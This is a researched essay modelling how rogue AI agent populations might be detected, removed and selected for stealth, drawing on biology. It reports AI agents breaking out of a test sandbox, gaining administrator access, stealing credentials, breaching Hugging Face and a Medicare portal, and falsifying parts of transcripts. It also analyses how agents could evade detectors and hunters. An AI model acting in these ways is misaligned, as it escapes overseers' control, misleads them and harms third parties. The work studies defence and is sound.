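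Detection on successive days may not be independent either. A detector that applies the same rule to the same behavior gives the same result every day, so an agent that passes once will keep passing. Repeated searching helps only if the searches differ or the agent's behavior changes. An agent that broke into new machines every day would keep giving defenders new chances to detect it, whereas one that sat quietly on a forgotten server might give them almost none. The quiet agent would add few new members to the population, but it could restart the population after defenders removed the others.

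### How long detection took in 2026

The July attack is the best-documented example of detection in practice. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether models can exploit known software flaws. They used Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, both as a message board and to reach the internet. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent doing both. The table lists the later signals and responses, based on OpenAI's account.

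| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about a port sweep | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | Alert after the overloaded server failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the system. Tests resumed on 7 July. |
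| 19 July | Alert about unusual use of internal access rights | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | Stolen Hugging Face credentials in an account the agents had used | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies linked their investigations. |

Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, as saying that the common failure in this and other incidents was a lack of monitoring. That fits the British test better than it fits OpenAI's. In June, OpenAI's tools raised a true alert and its staff correctly identified the cause, but the run continued anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. More sensitive tools would have helped only with the missed signs.

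Slow responses mattered because the agents moved quickly. Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw less than two days after the rebuilt server went online. They ran their first command on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and had administrator access to several groups of its machines within 13 hours. OpenAI began stopping the runs eight days after that first command. A population that doubled every three days would grow about sixfold in eight days. Even the five and a half hours between the last alert and the first shutdowns gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets and take full control of an underlying machine.

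Removed agents also left behind things that other agents could use. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders counting only active agents would have missed this, because the earlier agents' work could help later ones even after the earlier agents had stopped running.

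Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could remove agents in bulk by blocking ExploitGym altogether. Even on its own infrastructure, where it had full power to act, OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down all known workloads that used the family of models chiefly involved. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. *Progress Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, judges that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment. It also judges that they could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. In July, most of the delay came before such an investigation began.

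This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at the company. But Wijk and colleagues state that their inquiry did not cover how OpenAI detected and investigated the attack.

The delays were longer in a second case. In June 2026, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program. OpenAI learned of the access in August, one to three months later, and reported it to the government in September. If rogue agents had the same chance of discovery each day and lasted two months on average, defenders would remove less than 2 per cent of them a day.

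### Who has the authority to act

After the July attack, OpenAI began paging responders at any hour for its most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run if the alert had counted as severe enough. OpenAI is also building tools to stop tests automatically when nobody answers.

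The rule suits a laboratory because a false alarm interrupts only the laboratory's own experiments. A cloud provider that followed it in the earlier example would have to investigate 10,000 false alarms within half an hour or suspend thousands of innocent customers, some of which might be hospitals. Providers are therefore likely to demand more evidence before acting, which gives agents more time on commercial clouds than in a laboratory.

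Defenders can also act only on their own organization's systems. OpenAI could halt the agents' runs, but only Hugging Face could change its passwords. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's server in its own records. Neither company's records had been enough alone, and Hugging Face's investigators were also hampered by AI models that refused to help them.

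The agents in this case had not tried very hard to hide their identity from human investigators, and they ran on a known company's servers. Agents that paid for hosting under false names would be harder to trace. Records may also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it look as if they had run a different command. OpenAI maintains that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each refers to. A company investigating agents on its own servers can keep logs out of their reach, but the owner of a hijacked machine may be unable to do so.

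Investigators also need different amounts of certainty for different purposes. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation of why an agent misbehaved could take weeks or months. Defenders need far less than a full investigation to shut an agent down, but a government deciding whether to treat an incident as a police or military matter needs to know who is responsible.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, an American research organization. Current and former officials and researchers played members of the US National Security Council in four runs of the same scenario. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted systems across the country, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were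 spreading worldwide.

The players wanted incompatible responses depending on who had launched the attack. They considered it an act of war if China was responsible, and in that case wanted to deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. But if rogue agents were responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could make an enemy of the country whose help it most needed. The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating possibly compromised data centers and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

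The exercise also exposed a gap in authority. Smith and colleagues note that the government would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks for information about the agents. Players wanted a plan to find, track and shut down compromised systems, and said that the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. Four role-playing sessions in 2025 cannot show how a real government would perform, and the scenario assumed that the agents had already spread very widely. But the week it allowed for attribution was not pessimistic, since OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days for attribution after the agents' first command on Hugging Face's systems, with both companies cooperating at the end.

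### Hunters that copy themselves

If people are the slow part of the process, defenders could automate more of it. An automated hunter would search for rogue agents and remove them without waiting for a person to approve each step. The least risky kind would run only on machines whose owners had installed it, as antivirus programs do. But it would not reach the neglected machines where agents might last longest.

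Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers much more extreme measures for a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. In the paper, which is also from RAND and which he describes as preliminary, he examines three options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to destroy electronics over a wide area, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools sent against the rogue system. A hunter that spreads between machines by itself may seem restrained compared with the first two.

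Such a hunter would need many of the abilities that make rogue agents dangerous. To run on machines whose owners had not installed it, it would have to break in, copy itself, and survive the owners' attempts to delete it. The growth equation also applies to hunters. If they copy themselves faster than people remove them, they will keep multiplying after the last rogue agent is gone, and defenders will have to hunt them too.

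In August 2003, an unknown programmer released a simple hunter program, a worm called Welchia. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the damaging Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Its search for more machines flooded networks with traffic, and administrators had to remove Welchia too, although its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004. An expiry date limits how long a hunter runs, but the hunter can still do harm before then, and one that can rewrite its own code may be able to remove the date.

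Defenders could instead make every hunter obey a central command, such as a stop signal signed with a secret key, but this would give rogue agents a reason to steal the key. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. A rogue population that captured a hunter's controls would gain access to every machine the hunter had reached, or could order the hunter to stop.

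False alarms would also do more damage. If hunters searched 10 million workloads with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent and acted on every alert, they would shut down about 10,000 legitimate workloads to remove 95 rogue ones. Governments might accept that in the emergency Vermeer has in mind. But if the agents were few and did odd jobs to pay for their hosting, the hunters would probably cause more harm than the agents.

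## How removal selects for agents that are harder to find

As defenders remove the agents they can detect, those they miss make up a growing share of the population. This happens even if no agent plans it or learns anything. Antibiotics have the same effect when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

### What selection needs

Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents in those differences (heredity), and the differences affect how long members survive or how many offspring they leave. Defenders would create the third condition by removing the agents they detect, because any detector responds to some traits and misses others.

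Heredity is easy for software because an agent that starts a copy from its own files can pass on its weights, code and notes. It can also pass on tools it has written for itself. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) counts such tools among the parts that a self-modifying agent can change and keep. If an agent had recorded which hosting companies shut down earlier copies, for example, every later copy would start with that record.

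Variation is less certain, because copying a file normally produces an identical file. Differences could still arise when agents edit their notes, write new tools, fine-tune their models or replace one open-weight model with another. A population that began with several separate escapes would be varied from the start.

Cadotte shows how far selection can shift a population's behavior without changing any agent in it. His example concerns authorized agents that sometimes make unauthorized copies. One variant does so at 1 per cent of its opportunities and the other at 51 per cent. At first, one agent in ten is of the riskier kind, so the population's average is 6 per cent, below a certified limit of 11 per cent. But the riskier agents leave twice as many descendants. After one generation they make up 18 per cent of the population and the average is 10.1 per cent. After two generations they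 make up 31 per cent and the average is 16.4 per cent, which exceeds the limit, though a developer who retested any single agent would find no change. Over eight generations with ten opportunities in each, the population makes about 22 unauthorized copies, compared with 4.8 if the mix had stayed the same.

### When eradication outruns selection

The removal rate can fall in the same way, with no change in the agents or the detectors. Suppose defenders are hunting 1,000 agents, of which 990 are of a visible kind whose numbers fall by 10 per cent a day. The other ten are stealthier, and their numbers fall by 3 per cent a day. If the losses are continuous, the number of visible agents for each stealthy one after *t* days is:

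99 × e^(−0.07*t*)

The exponent contains 0.07 because the two kinds decline at rates 7 percentage points apart. The shares become equal when *t* = ln(99)/0.07, or after about 66 days (about 61 if the losses come once a day). By then the population's average loss has dropped from 9.9 to 6.5 per cent a day, but only one or two agents of each kind remain. Fast removal can therefore nearly eliminate the population before selection makes much difference.

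Defenders have a harder time if the population is large when they start. With 100,000 agents in the same proportions, the two kinds still become equally common on day 66, but about 140 of each remain. From then on, defenders are mostly hunting the stealthier kind. The expected number of agents takes about 230 days to fall to one, twice as long as it would if all the agents had been visible.

In both cases the stealthier agents still die out, but more slowly. Suppose instead that the ten stealthier agents grow by 3 per cent a day while the other 990 decline as before. After six weeks the total has fallen to about 50, and defenders might well think they have nearly finished. About five months after the start, it is back at 1,000. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue, in which a population heading for extinction survives because a variant that can grow under the new conditions takes over.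 Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, derive the U-shaped curve that the size of such a population follows over time.

The difference between declining slowly and growing also matters in medicine. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, connect research on drug resistance with the theory of rescue, which conservation biologists developed for endangered species. They count a variant as resistant only if its numbers grow under treatment. By that standard, the ten agents that declined by 3 per cent a day were not resistant.

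### The chance that an evasive lineage arises

A population with no such variant at the start may still produce one during the hunt. The risk depends on agent-days, the number of active agents added up over every day. Let *u* be the rate, per agent-day, of inherited changes that turn a shrinking lineage into a growing one, and let *p* be the chance that a lineage with such a change takes hold. The first few agents with the change may all disappear by bad luck, so *p* is less than 1. Over *A* agent-days, the expected number of evasive lineages that take hold is *A* × *u* × *p*. If the changes are rare and independent, the chance of getting none is exp(−*A* × *u* × *p*), and the chance of at least one is:

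1 − exp(−*A* × *u* × *p*)

A population of *N*₀ agents that shrinks by a fraction *r* each day accumulates *N*₀/*r* agent-days before it dies out. Orr and Unckless apply the same reasoning to genes, using generations instead of days, and expect *N*₀*u*/*r* new copies of a rescuing mutation before extinction. They set *p* at about twice the mutant's net growth rate per generation, so a *p* of 0.2 means the lineage grows by about 10 per cent a generation.

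Nobody has measured *u* or *p* for AI agents, so the table uses illustrative values of *u* = 0.0001, or one such change in every 10,000 agent-days, and *p* = 0.2. It also assumes that defenders do not improve their detectors.

| Population | Agent-days | Chance of an evasive lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, declining 10% a day | 10,000 | 18% |
| 1,000 agents, declining 20% a day | 5,000 | 10% |
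| 50 agents at an endemic level, for one year | 18,250 | 31% |
| 50 agents at an endemic level, for five years | 91,250 | 84% |

The endemic population has only a twentieth as many agents as the declining one had at the start, but after 200 days it has accumulated as many agent-days. If defenders can choose between finishing off a population and holding it at a level that does little damage, holding it may therefore do more harm than the present damage suggests. The wait for an escape variant in a population of constant size follows an exponential distribution, as *Risk of rapid evolutionary escape from biomedical interventions targeting SARS-CoV-2 spike protein* shows for a virus. With 50 agents, the average wait is 1,000 days. If no escape variant has appeared in four years, one is as likely to appear in the fifth year as it was in the first.

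The percentages depend heavily on *u*. If *u* were ten times smaller, the 1,000 declining agents would have only a 2 per cent chance of producing an evasive lineage, and the endemic population would have a 17 per cent chance in five years. If *u* were ten times larger, the chances would be 86 per cent and close to 100 per cent respectively. The ranking of the populations is more reliable than any number in the table.

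Variants that exist before the hunt may matter more than new ones. Orr and Unckless find that existing variants are the more likely source of rescue when their starting share of the population exceeds *u*/*r*, which here is one in 1,000. A single agent that is already evasive enough to grow has a 20 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage, slightly higher than the chance from all new changes combined. With ten such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 89 per cent. A thousand copies of one agent are therefore safer to hunt than a thousand agents from many sources, which are more likely to include an evasive variant already.

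Experiments with bacteria support the general picture. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg (2013) exposed hundreds of bacterial populations to different doses of the antibiotic streptomycin. Population size and initial genetic diversity affected which populations persisted and evolved resistance. All the treated populations shrank at first, and those that shrank least were the most likely to recover. Stronger treatment favours resistant variants more, but it also leaves fewer bacteria to produce them.

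### What stealth costs

Alexander and colleagues define the cost of resistance as the growth a resistant variant loses, compared with its ancestor, when there is no drug. An agent that hid by breaking into fewer machines would have a similar disadvantage, because it would add fewer agents to the population.

Under the growth equation, if all the risk of removal comes from attempts to add agents, making fewer attempts slows a lineage's growth or decline but cannot reverse it. Suppose each attempt yields 0.1 new agents on average and carries a 20 per cent risk of removal. A lineage whose agents each make one attempt a day shrinks by 10 per cent a day. If they each make one attempt every ten days, the lineage shrinks by 1 per cent a day and lasts ten times as long.

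Agents also lose machines for reasons unrelated to what they do, as when an owner replaces a computer or reinstalls its software. If this removes 2 per cent of agents a day, a lineage must add new members at least that fast to survive, and faster if it has other losses. Agents so quiet that they spread more slowly than this would die out even if no detector found them. Routine reinstallation is therefore a useful defense against the agents that detectors are worst at finding.

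The more dangerous changes are those that lower the risk of removal without slowing reproduction, such as a change to a feature of the code that a detector recognizes but the agent doesn't need. Defenders can make these changes rarer by using several detectors that respond to different evidence. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* puts the rate at which a virus escapes two defenses at once at roughly the product of the two single rates. By the same calculation, if each change an agent needs arises once in 10,000 agent-days, both arise together about once in 100 million.

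Each escape mutation in that model also multiplies the virus's reproduction rate by 1 − *c*. If evading one detector cut an agent's reproduction rate by 10 per cent, evading five would cut it by 41 per cent. Having several detectors helps less if many places use only one of them, because agents could survive in those poorly defended places while adapting to the detectors one at a time. A single change, such as moving to machines that no detector covers, might also defeat all of them at once.

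### Partial control in chickens and rabbits

The effect of a partial control depends on which step it blocks. Gandon, Mackinnon and colleagues modelled partially protective vaccines in *Imperfect vaccination*, published in the early 2000s. A parasite that kills its host quickly normally has less time to spread. A vaccine that slows the parasite's growth inside the host keeps the host alive, which reduces this disadvantage. Strains that are deadlier to the unvaccinated can then do better, and their evolution may prevent eradication. By contrast, vaccines that prevent infection favour milder strains.

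*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the idea on Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens. The vaccines prevent illness but not infection or spread. The team infected vaccinated and unvaccinated chicks with five strains of the virus. The two deadliest strains killed every unvaccinated bird within ten days, before it had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds infected with these two strains lived much longer and shed several orders of magnitude more virus.

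In a second experiment, the researchers housed infected birds with healthy, unvaccinated ones. The two deadliest strains did not spread from unvaccinated birds, but they spread from vaccinated birds to every companion and killed them all. A third, slightly less lethal strain spread in both cases, though faster from vaccinated birds.

This experiment shows that vaccination can keep very lethal strains in circulation, but Read and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show vaccination produced them. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* points to another possible cause, the spread of large, crowded farms in the early 1960s, before vaccination against Marek's disease began in 1970. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which 'imperfect vaccines' encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, note that the original theory relies heavily on one particular trade-off between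 transmission, death and recovery. Vaccination can also help unvaccinated chickens, which *Livestock disease resilience* reports were less likely to fall ill in later experiments if they caught the virus from vaccinated birds.

Marek's disease is also an imperfect analogy for evasion, because Read and colleagues distinguish the evolution of deadlier strains from immune escape, in which a pathogen changes the features that the immune system recognizes. The closest counterpart to a deadlier strain would be an agent that takes so much of a hijacked machine's capacity that the owner soon notices and wipes it. If a provider limited how much capacity such an agent could take but left it free to run and copy itself, owners would notice less, and the agents that try to take the most would last longer and make more copies. A patch that kept agents off the machine would not give them this advantage.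 Nobody has tested this with AI agents.

Rabbits in Australia are closer to a hunted population. In 1950, the authorities released the mosquito-borne myxoma virus to control the European rabbits that were ruining crops and pasture. The virus reduced their numbers by more than 90 per cent. According to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*, the virologist Frank Fenner showed two years later that the rabbits were evolving resistance. After each annual outbreak, he infected young wild rabbits with a standard strain of the virus, and fewer died each time. Rabbits mostly became better at surviving the disease, not at avoiding infection. A population that has lost nine-tenths of its members can evidently still adapt quickly if the survivors differ from one another and breed fast.

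The virus also changed. The original strain killed 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits, but *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* reports that strains with fatality rates of 60 to 95 per cent came to dominate in the wild. Rabbits with these strains lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that the virus did not become harmless because the rabbits' immune systems could control the mildest strains. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* notes that slightly weaker strains had taken over within two years, even though people kept releasing the original lethal strain.

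Australians wanted the virus to kill rabbits, but selection favoured the strains that spread best. Defenders who release hunter programs that copy themselves could face the same problem. If the hunters could vary and pass on their differences, the most common ones would in time be those that copied themselves best, whether or not they removed many rogue agents.

### Whether AI populations would evolve

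Removal favours agents that are hard to remove, but that alone doesn't give them a drive to dominate, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria without giving them one. This is a narrower prediction than the one Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made in 2023 in the best-known case that natural selection will shape AI. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich summarize his argument as saying that competition will give AI systems the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources that are typical of evolved creatures. They find it unconvincing as it stands, because evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Hendrycks was right that the traits that help a system spread can differ from those its developers intended, and Cadotte builds on this point.

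*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection comes from an open environment. According to an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three researchers think AI agents may soon meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution and would then be particularly hard to control. Any imperfect attempt to control the agents' reproduction would favour traits that help them escape control, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*.

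Boudry's published reply, "Domesticated, not feral", describes evolvable AI as "not yet a Darwinian threat". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he still agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate needs more evolutionary thinking and pays too much attention to the threshold of human-level intelligence. Domestication is a good description of AI today. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) makes a similar point, that people will at first decide which systems get computing power and therefore which lineages grow. The description would not fit a hunted population, which by definition has already escaped that control. The doubt about such a population is whether its members would vary enough and pass on their differences.

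*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues that heritable variation does not occur naturally in modern AI systems, because many models are single units that cannot generate it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model can reproduce with heritable variation, but that a lineage stops evolving once it copies itself perfectly. If rogue agents only copied their files, *u* would be close to zero and selection could act only on the starting mix of agents. This objection is strong for model weights but weaker for notes, tools and instructions, which agents rewrite as they work.

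Agents might also prevent change on purpose. An agent with goals of its own would have a reason to make sure its successors shared them, and could compare each copy with the original before starting it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 and found, in Cadotte's account, that a formal system can have difficulty establishing that an equally strong successor is trustworthy. An exact copy avoids this difficulty. But an agent can keep its goals fixed while changing how it hides. Agents that refused to change anything would all share whatever feature defenders had learned to recognize, so defenders could easily remove them in bulk, leaving lineages that were less careful about preventing change.

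The best-supported objection is that agents can adapt without selection. OpenAI's agents did so in July, when they found a second way onto the internet after staff had closed the first. *Evolutionary rescue by aneuploidy in tumors exposed to anticancer drugs* lists two ways a population can survive a hostile change without genetic modification: moving elsewhere and adjusting within a lifetime. Agents could do both, and unlike most organisms, they could also pass on what they learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes this kind of inheritance, called Lamarckian, from Darwinian evolution.

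Learning makes the figures in the table worse for defenders. If agents shared a successful way of hiding with the whole population, that method would no longer depend on the survival of the agent that discovered it. If sharing raised *p* from 0.2 to 1, the risk from the 1,000 declining agents would rise from 18 to 63 per cent, even if discoveries were no more frequent. Agents that searched for ways to hide would also raise *u*.

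Selection preserves a trait that works even if no agent understands why, but learning requires information. An agent that disappears usually cannot tell the others what gave it away, and the survivors may draw the wrong lesson from its absence. Defenders can make learning harder by removing every known member of a lineage at once, which leaves few survivors to compare what happened. Removing agents one by one, by a method they can observe, would give the rest time and clues to work out how they are being found.

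## What host–parasite coevolution shows about lasting contests

The calculations of how a hunted population might escape assumed that defenders kept using the same detectors. Real defenders would adapt, and biologists have studied many pairs of species in which both sides adapt to each other. Some of these contests stop after a round or two because one side acquires a defense that the other can't overcome. Others escalate for hundreds of generations, or go through cycles in which old types become common again. According to AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals 70 Million Years of Host-Parasite Genetic Arms Race* (2024), a University of Basel group found that hosts and parasites can keep adapting to each other without interruption for many millions of years.

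### Arms races and the gene-for-gene model

Biologists often explain arms races with the gene-for-gene model, which Harold Flor developed from his work on flax and the rust fungus that attacks it. A host with a resistance gene recognizes a particular product of the parasite and blocks the infection. A parasite without that product gets past the defense. Hosts can accumulate resistance genes, and parasites can accumulate ways past them. In this example, hosts can have up to two defenses:

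| | Host without defenses | Host with defense A | Host with defenses A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original parasite | Infects | Fails | Fails |
| Parasite that evades A | Infects | Infects | Fails |
| Parasite that evades A and B | Infects | Infects | Infects |

Suppose no host has a defense at first. If a mutant host acquires defense A, no existing parasite can infect it, and its descendants take over. The original parasite then has almost nothing to infect, so a parasite that evades A spreads. A host that adds defense B takes over next, followed by a parasite that evades both defenses. The contest is an arms race because this last parasite can infect every earlier host as well as the current one.

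The same contest can become a cycle when resistance and evasion each reduce fitness. Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014) illustrate this in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* with a case in which infection halves a host's fitness, resistance reduces it by 5 per cent, and the ability to infect every host reduces the parasite's fitness by 10 per cent. A host's fitness here is its rate of reproduction relative to that of a healthy host without defenses. Suppose defense A is the only one available and every host meets one parasite. While the original parasite is common, defended hosts have a fitness of 0.95 and undefended ones 0.5. Once nearly all parasites evade the defense, they infect both kinds of host, and defended hosts do slightly worse (0.475 against 0.5) because the defense still slows their reproduction but no longer protects them. Undefended hosts become common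 again. Once they exceed 90 per cent of the population, the original parasite outcompetes its slower-reproducing rival, and the defense becomes useful again.

### Fluctuating selection and the matching-allele model

In the matching-allele model, a parasite can infect only the hosts whose type it matches, because other hosts recognize it as foreign:

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite a | Infects | Fails |
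| Parasite b | Fails | Infects |

Each parasite does well when the hosts it matches are common, so neither is better in general. Each host does well when few parasites match it. The next table shows how a hypothetical population changes when A hosts start out common. In each round, every host meets one parasite at random, infection halves the host's offspring, and parasites multiply in proportion to the number of hosts they infect.

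| Round | Share of hosts that are type A | Share of parasites that are type a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 98% |
| 6 | 17% | 95% |
| 9 | 9% | 3% |
| 12 | 43% | Under 0.1% |
| 15 | 86% | Under 0.1% |
| 18 | 98% | 55% |

Parasite a spreads because A hosts are common, and it remains the most common parasite for several rounds after they become rare. By round 9 parasite b has replaced it, and the A hosts recover because almost nothing can infect them. Parasite a then comes back. At its lowest point it makes up about one parasite in 6,600, so in a small population it would probably disappear by chance. The cycle would then stop unless mutation or migration restored parasite a.

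Real species fall between the two models. Råberg and colleagues exposed nine strains of a toxic alga to ten strains of a parasite. Of the 90 combinations, 70 always led to infection and five never did. But most of the variation in fitness that depended on the pairing came from changes in ranking, in which the strain that did best against one opponent did worse against another. Such changes favour fluctuating selection. Bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, tend to fit the gene-for-gene model better. Dennehy (2012), in *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, cites an analysis of 37 studies in which specialist phages mostly infected a subset of the hosts that generalists could infect. The infection pattern doesn't determine the dynamics, however. Best, Ashby and colleagues (2017) report in *Host–parasite fluctuating selection in the absence of specificity*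 that fluctuating selection can also arise without close matching between host and parasite strains.

### How time-shift experiments tell them apart

Researchers can test which kind of coevolution is happening by keeping samples from different dates and exposing hosts from one date to parasites from earlier, the same and later dates. In an arms race, later parasites infect a given host more often than earlier ones do. Under fluctuating selection, parasites from around the host's own time infect it most often, and earlier and later ones infect it less often.

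The peak need not be at the host's own time. In the hypothetical population above, parasites from round 3 would infect 18 per cent of the hosts from round 6, those from round 6 would infect 20 per cent, those from round 9 would infect 82 per cent, and those from round 20 only 17 per cent. The most dangerous parasites come from slightly later because parasites take time to catch up with a change in the hosts. A researcher who stopped sampling at round 9 would see infection only rise and might conclude that this was an arms race. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* warns of the same mistake in real data.

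Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with a phage for several hundred bacterial generations, regularly transferring the culture to fresh medium. They then tested phages against bacteria from past, present and future populations. As in an arms race, the bacteria had become resistant to a wider range of phages, and the phages could infect a wider range of bacteria. The contest was notably long. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that in early experiments, mostly with *Escherichia coli*, after half to one and a half cycles of adaptation the bacteria usually evolved a resistance that the phage could not overcome.

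Later work on the same bacterium and phage found that their arms race does not continue indefinitely. In *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011), Hall and colleagues combined infection tests with genetic data on the phage's tail fibre, which helps it infect bacteria. They found that the arms race slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. Dennehy reports that resistance and infectivity levelled off at intermediate values, although some populations contained phages that could infect every host and bacteria that could resist every phage. The mutations needed for broader resistance and infectivity were therefore possible. Hall and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the growing disadvantage of being a generalist. In *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (2025), Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova describe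 the same shift in a sixty-round study of this pair.

If extra defenses use up an organism's resources, arms races should be easier to sustain where food is plentiful. In *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014) varied the nutrients and found that more food shifted the contest from fluctuating selection towards an arms race. Another team grew the same species in soil, which has fewer nutrients than laboratory medium, and observed fluctuating selection. Short experiments in rich medium may therefore have made arms races look more common than they are in nature.

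### Parasites revived from pond mud

Water fleas and some of their parasites produce dormant stages that can survive in mud for decades, leaving samples from the past that few wild populations provide. In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (2007), Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues took two cores from a Belgian pond and cut them into two-centimetre layers, each covering about two to four years. The oldest layer was up to 39 years old. The team hatched the water flea *Daphnia magna* from each layer and exposed it to a parasitic bacterium, *Pasteuria ramosa*, from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

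Parasites from the same layer infected 65 per cent of the fleas on average, compared with 55 per cent for past parasites and 57 per cent for future ones. They did better than past parasites at 10 of 13 depths, and better than future ones at 11. Fluctuating selection predicts this pattern, though the evidence is not overwhelming. The effect was clear in the first experiment, which used three parasite samples per layer, but not in the second, which used one. An earlier study elsewhere, which compared parasites only a year apart, found no sign of coevolution.

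The team also built a matching-allele model of the pond. As in the hypothetical population, parasites from slightly later than their hosts were the most infective. But each layer of mud mixed 10 to 20 generations of *Daphnia*, and when the researchers averaged the model's results over a similar period, parasites from the same time as the hosts became the most infective. A different layer thickness could have hidden the pattern altogether.

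Infectivity showed no overall trend across the layers, so neither side gained on that measure. But over the same period, the parasites came to produce more spores and to reduce the fleas' reproduction by more. Measuring only how often infection succeeded would have missed the growing harm to the hosts. Similarly, the share of rogue agents that evade detection could stay constant while each undetected agent becomes able to do more damage.

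### What decides which side leads

Parasites usually have shorter generations than their hosts, so selection acts on more generations of parasites than of hosts in the same period. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) gives typical generation times of under an hour for a phage and under a day for its bacterial host. A mildew's generation takes 7 to 12 days, while that of the plant it infects takes three months. An exception is a yeast that infects a species of the water flea *Daphnia*. Its generation takes 10 to 20 days, compared with about a week for its host.

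Speed alone does not decide the contest, and bacteria often drive phages to extinction in the laboratory. Dennehy attributes this to the bacteria having the easier task. Many mutations can make them resistant by removing or altering the molecule the phage attaches to, while the phage needs a rarer mutation that lets it attach to something new. As resistance spreads, fewer phages are left to produce that mutation. Richard Lenski and Bruce Levin estimated that a suitable mutant would take more than seven years to appear in a small culture with a million phages per millilitre.

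A side that falls behind can still survive. Kashiwagi and Yomo (2011), in *Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ*, kept *E. coli* together with a phage whose genome mutates roughly ten to a thousand times as often as the bacterium's. Both survived the 54-day experiment. The phage adapted and multiplied better in the evolved bacteria than its ancestor did, but not enough to make up for the bacteria's gains. It increased only about tenfold in them, whereas its ancestor had increased about ten-thousandfold in the original bacteria.

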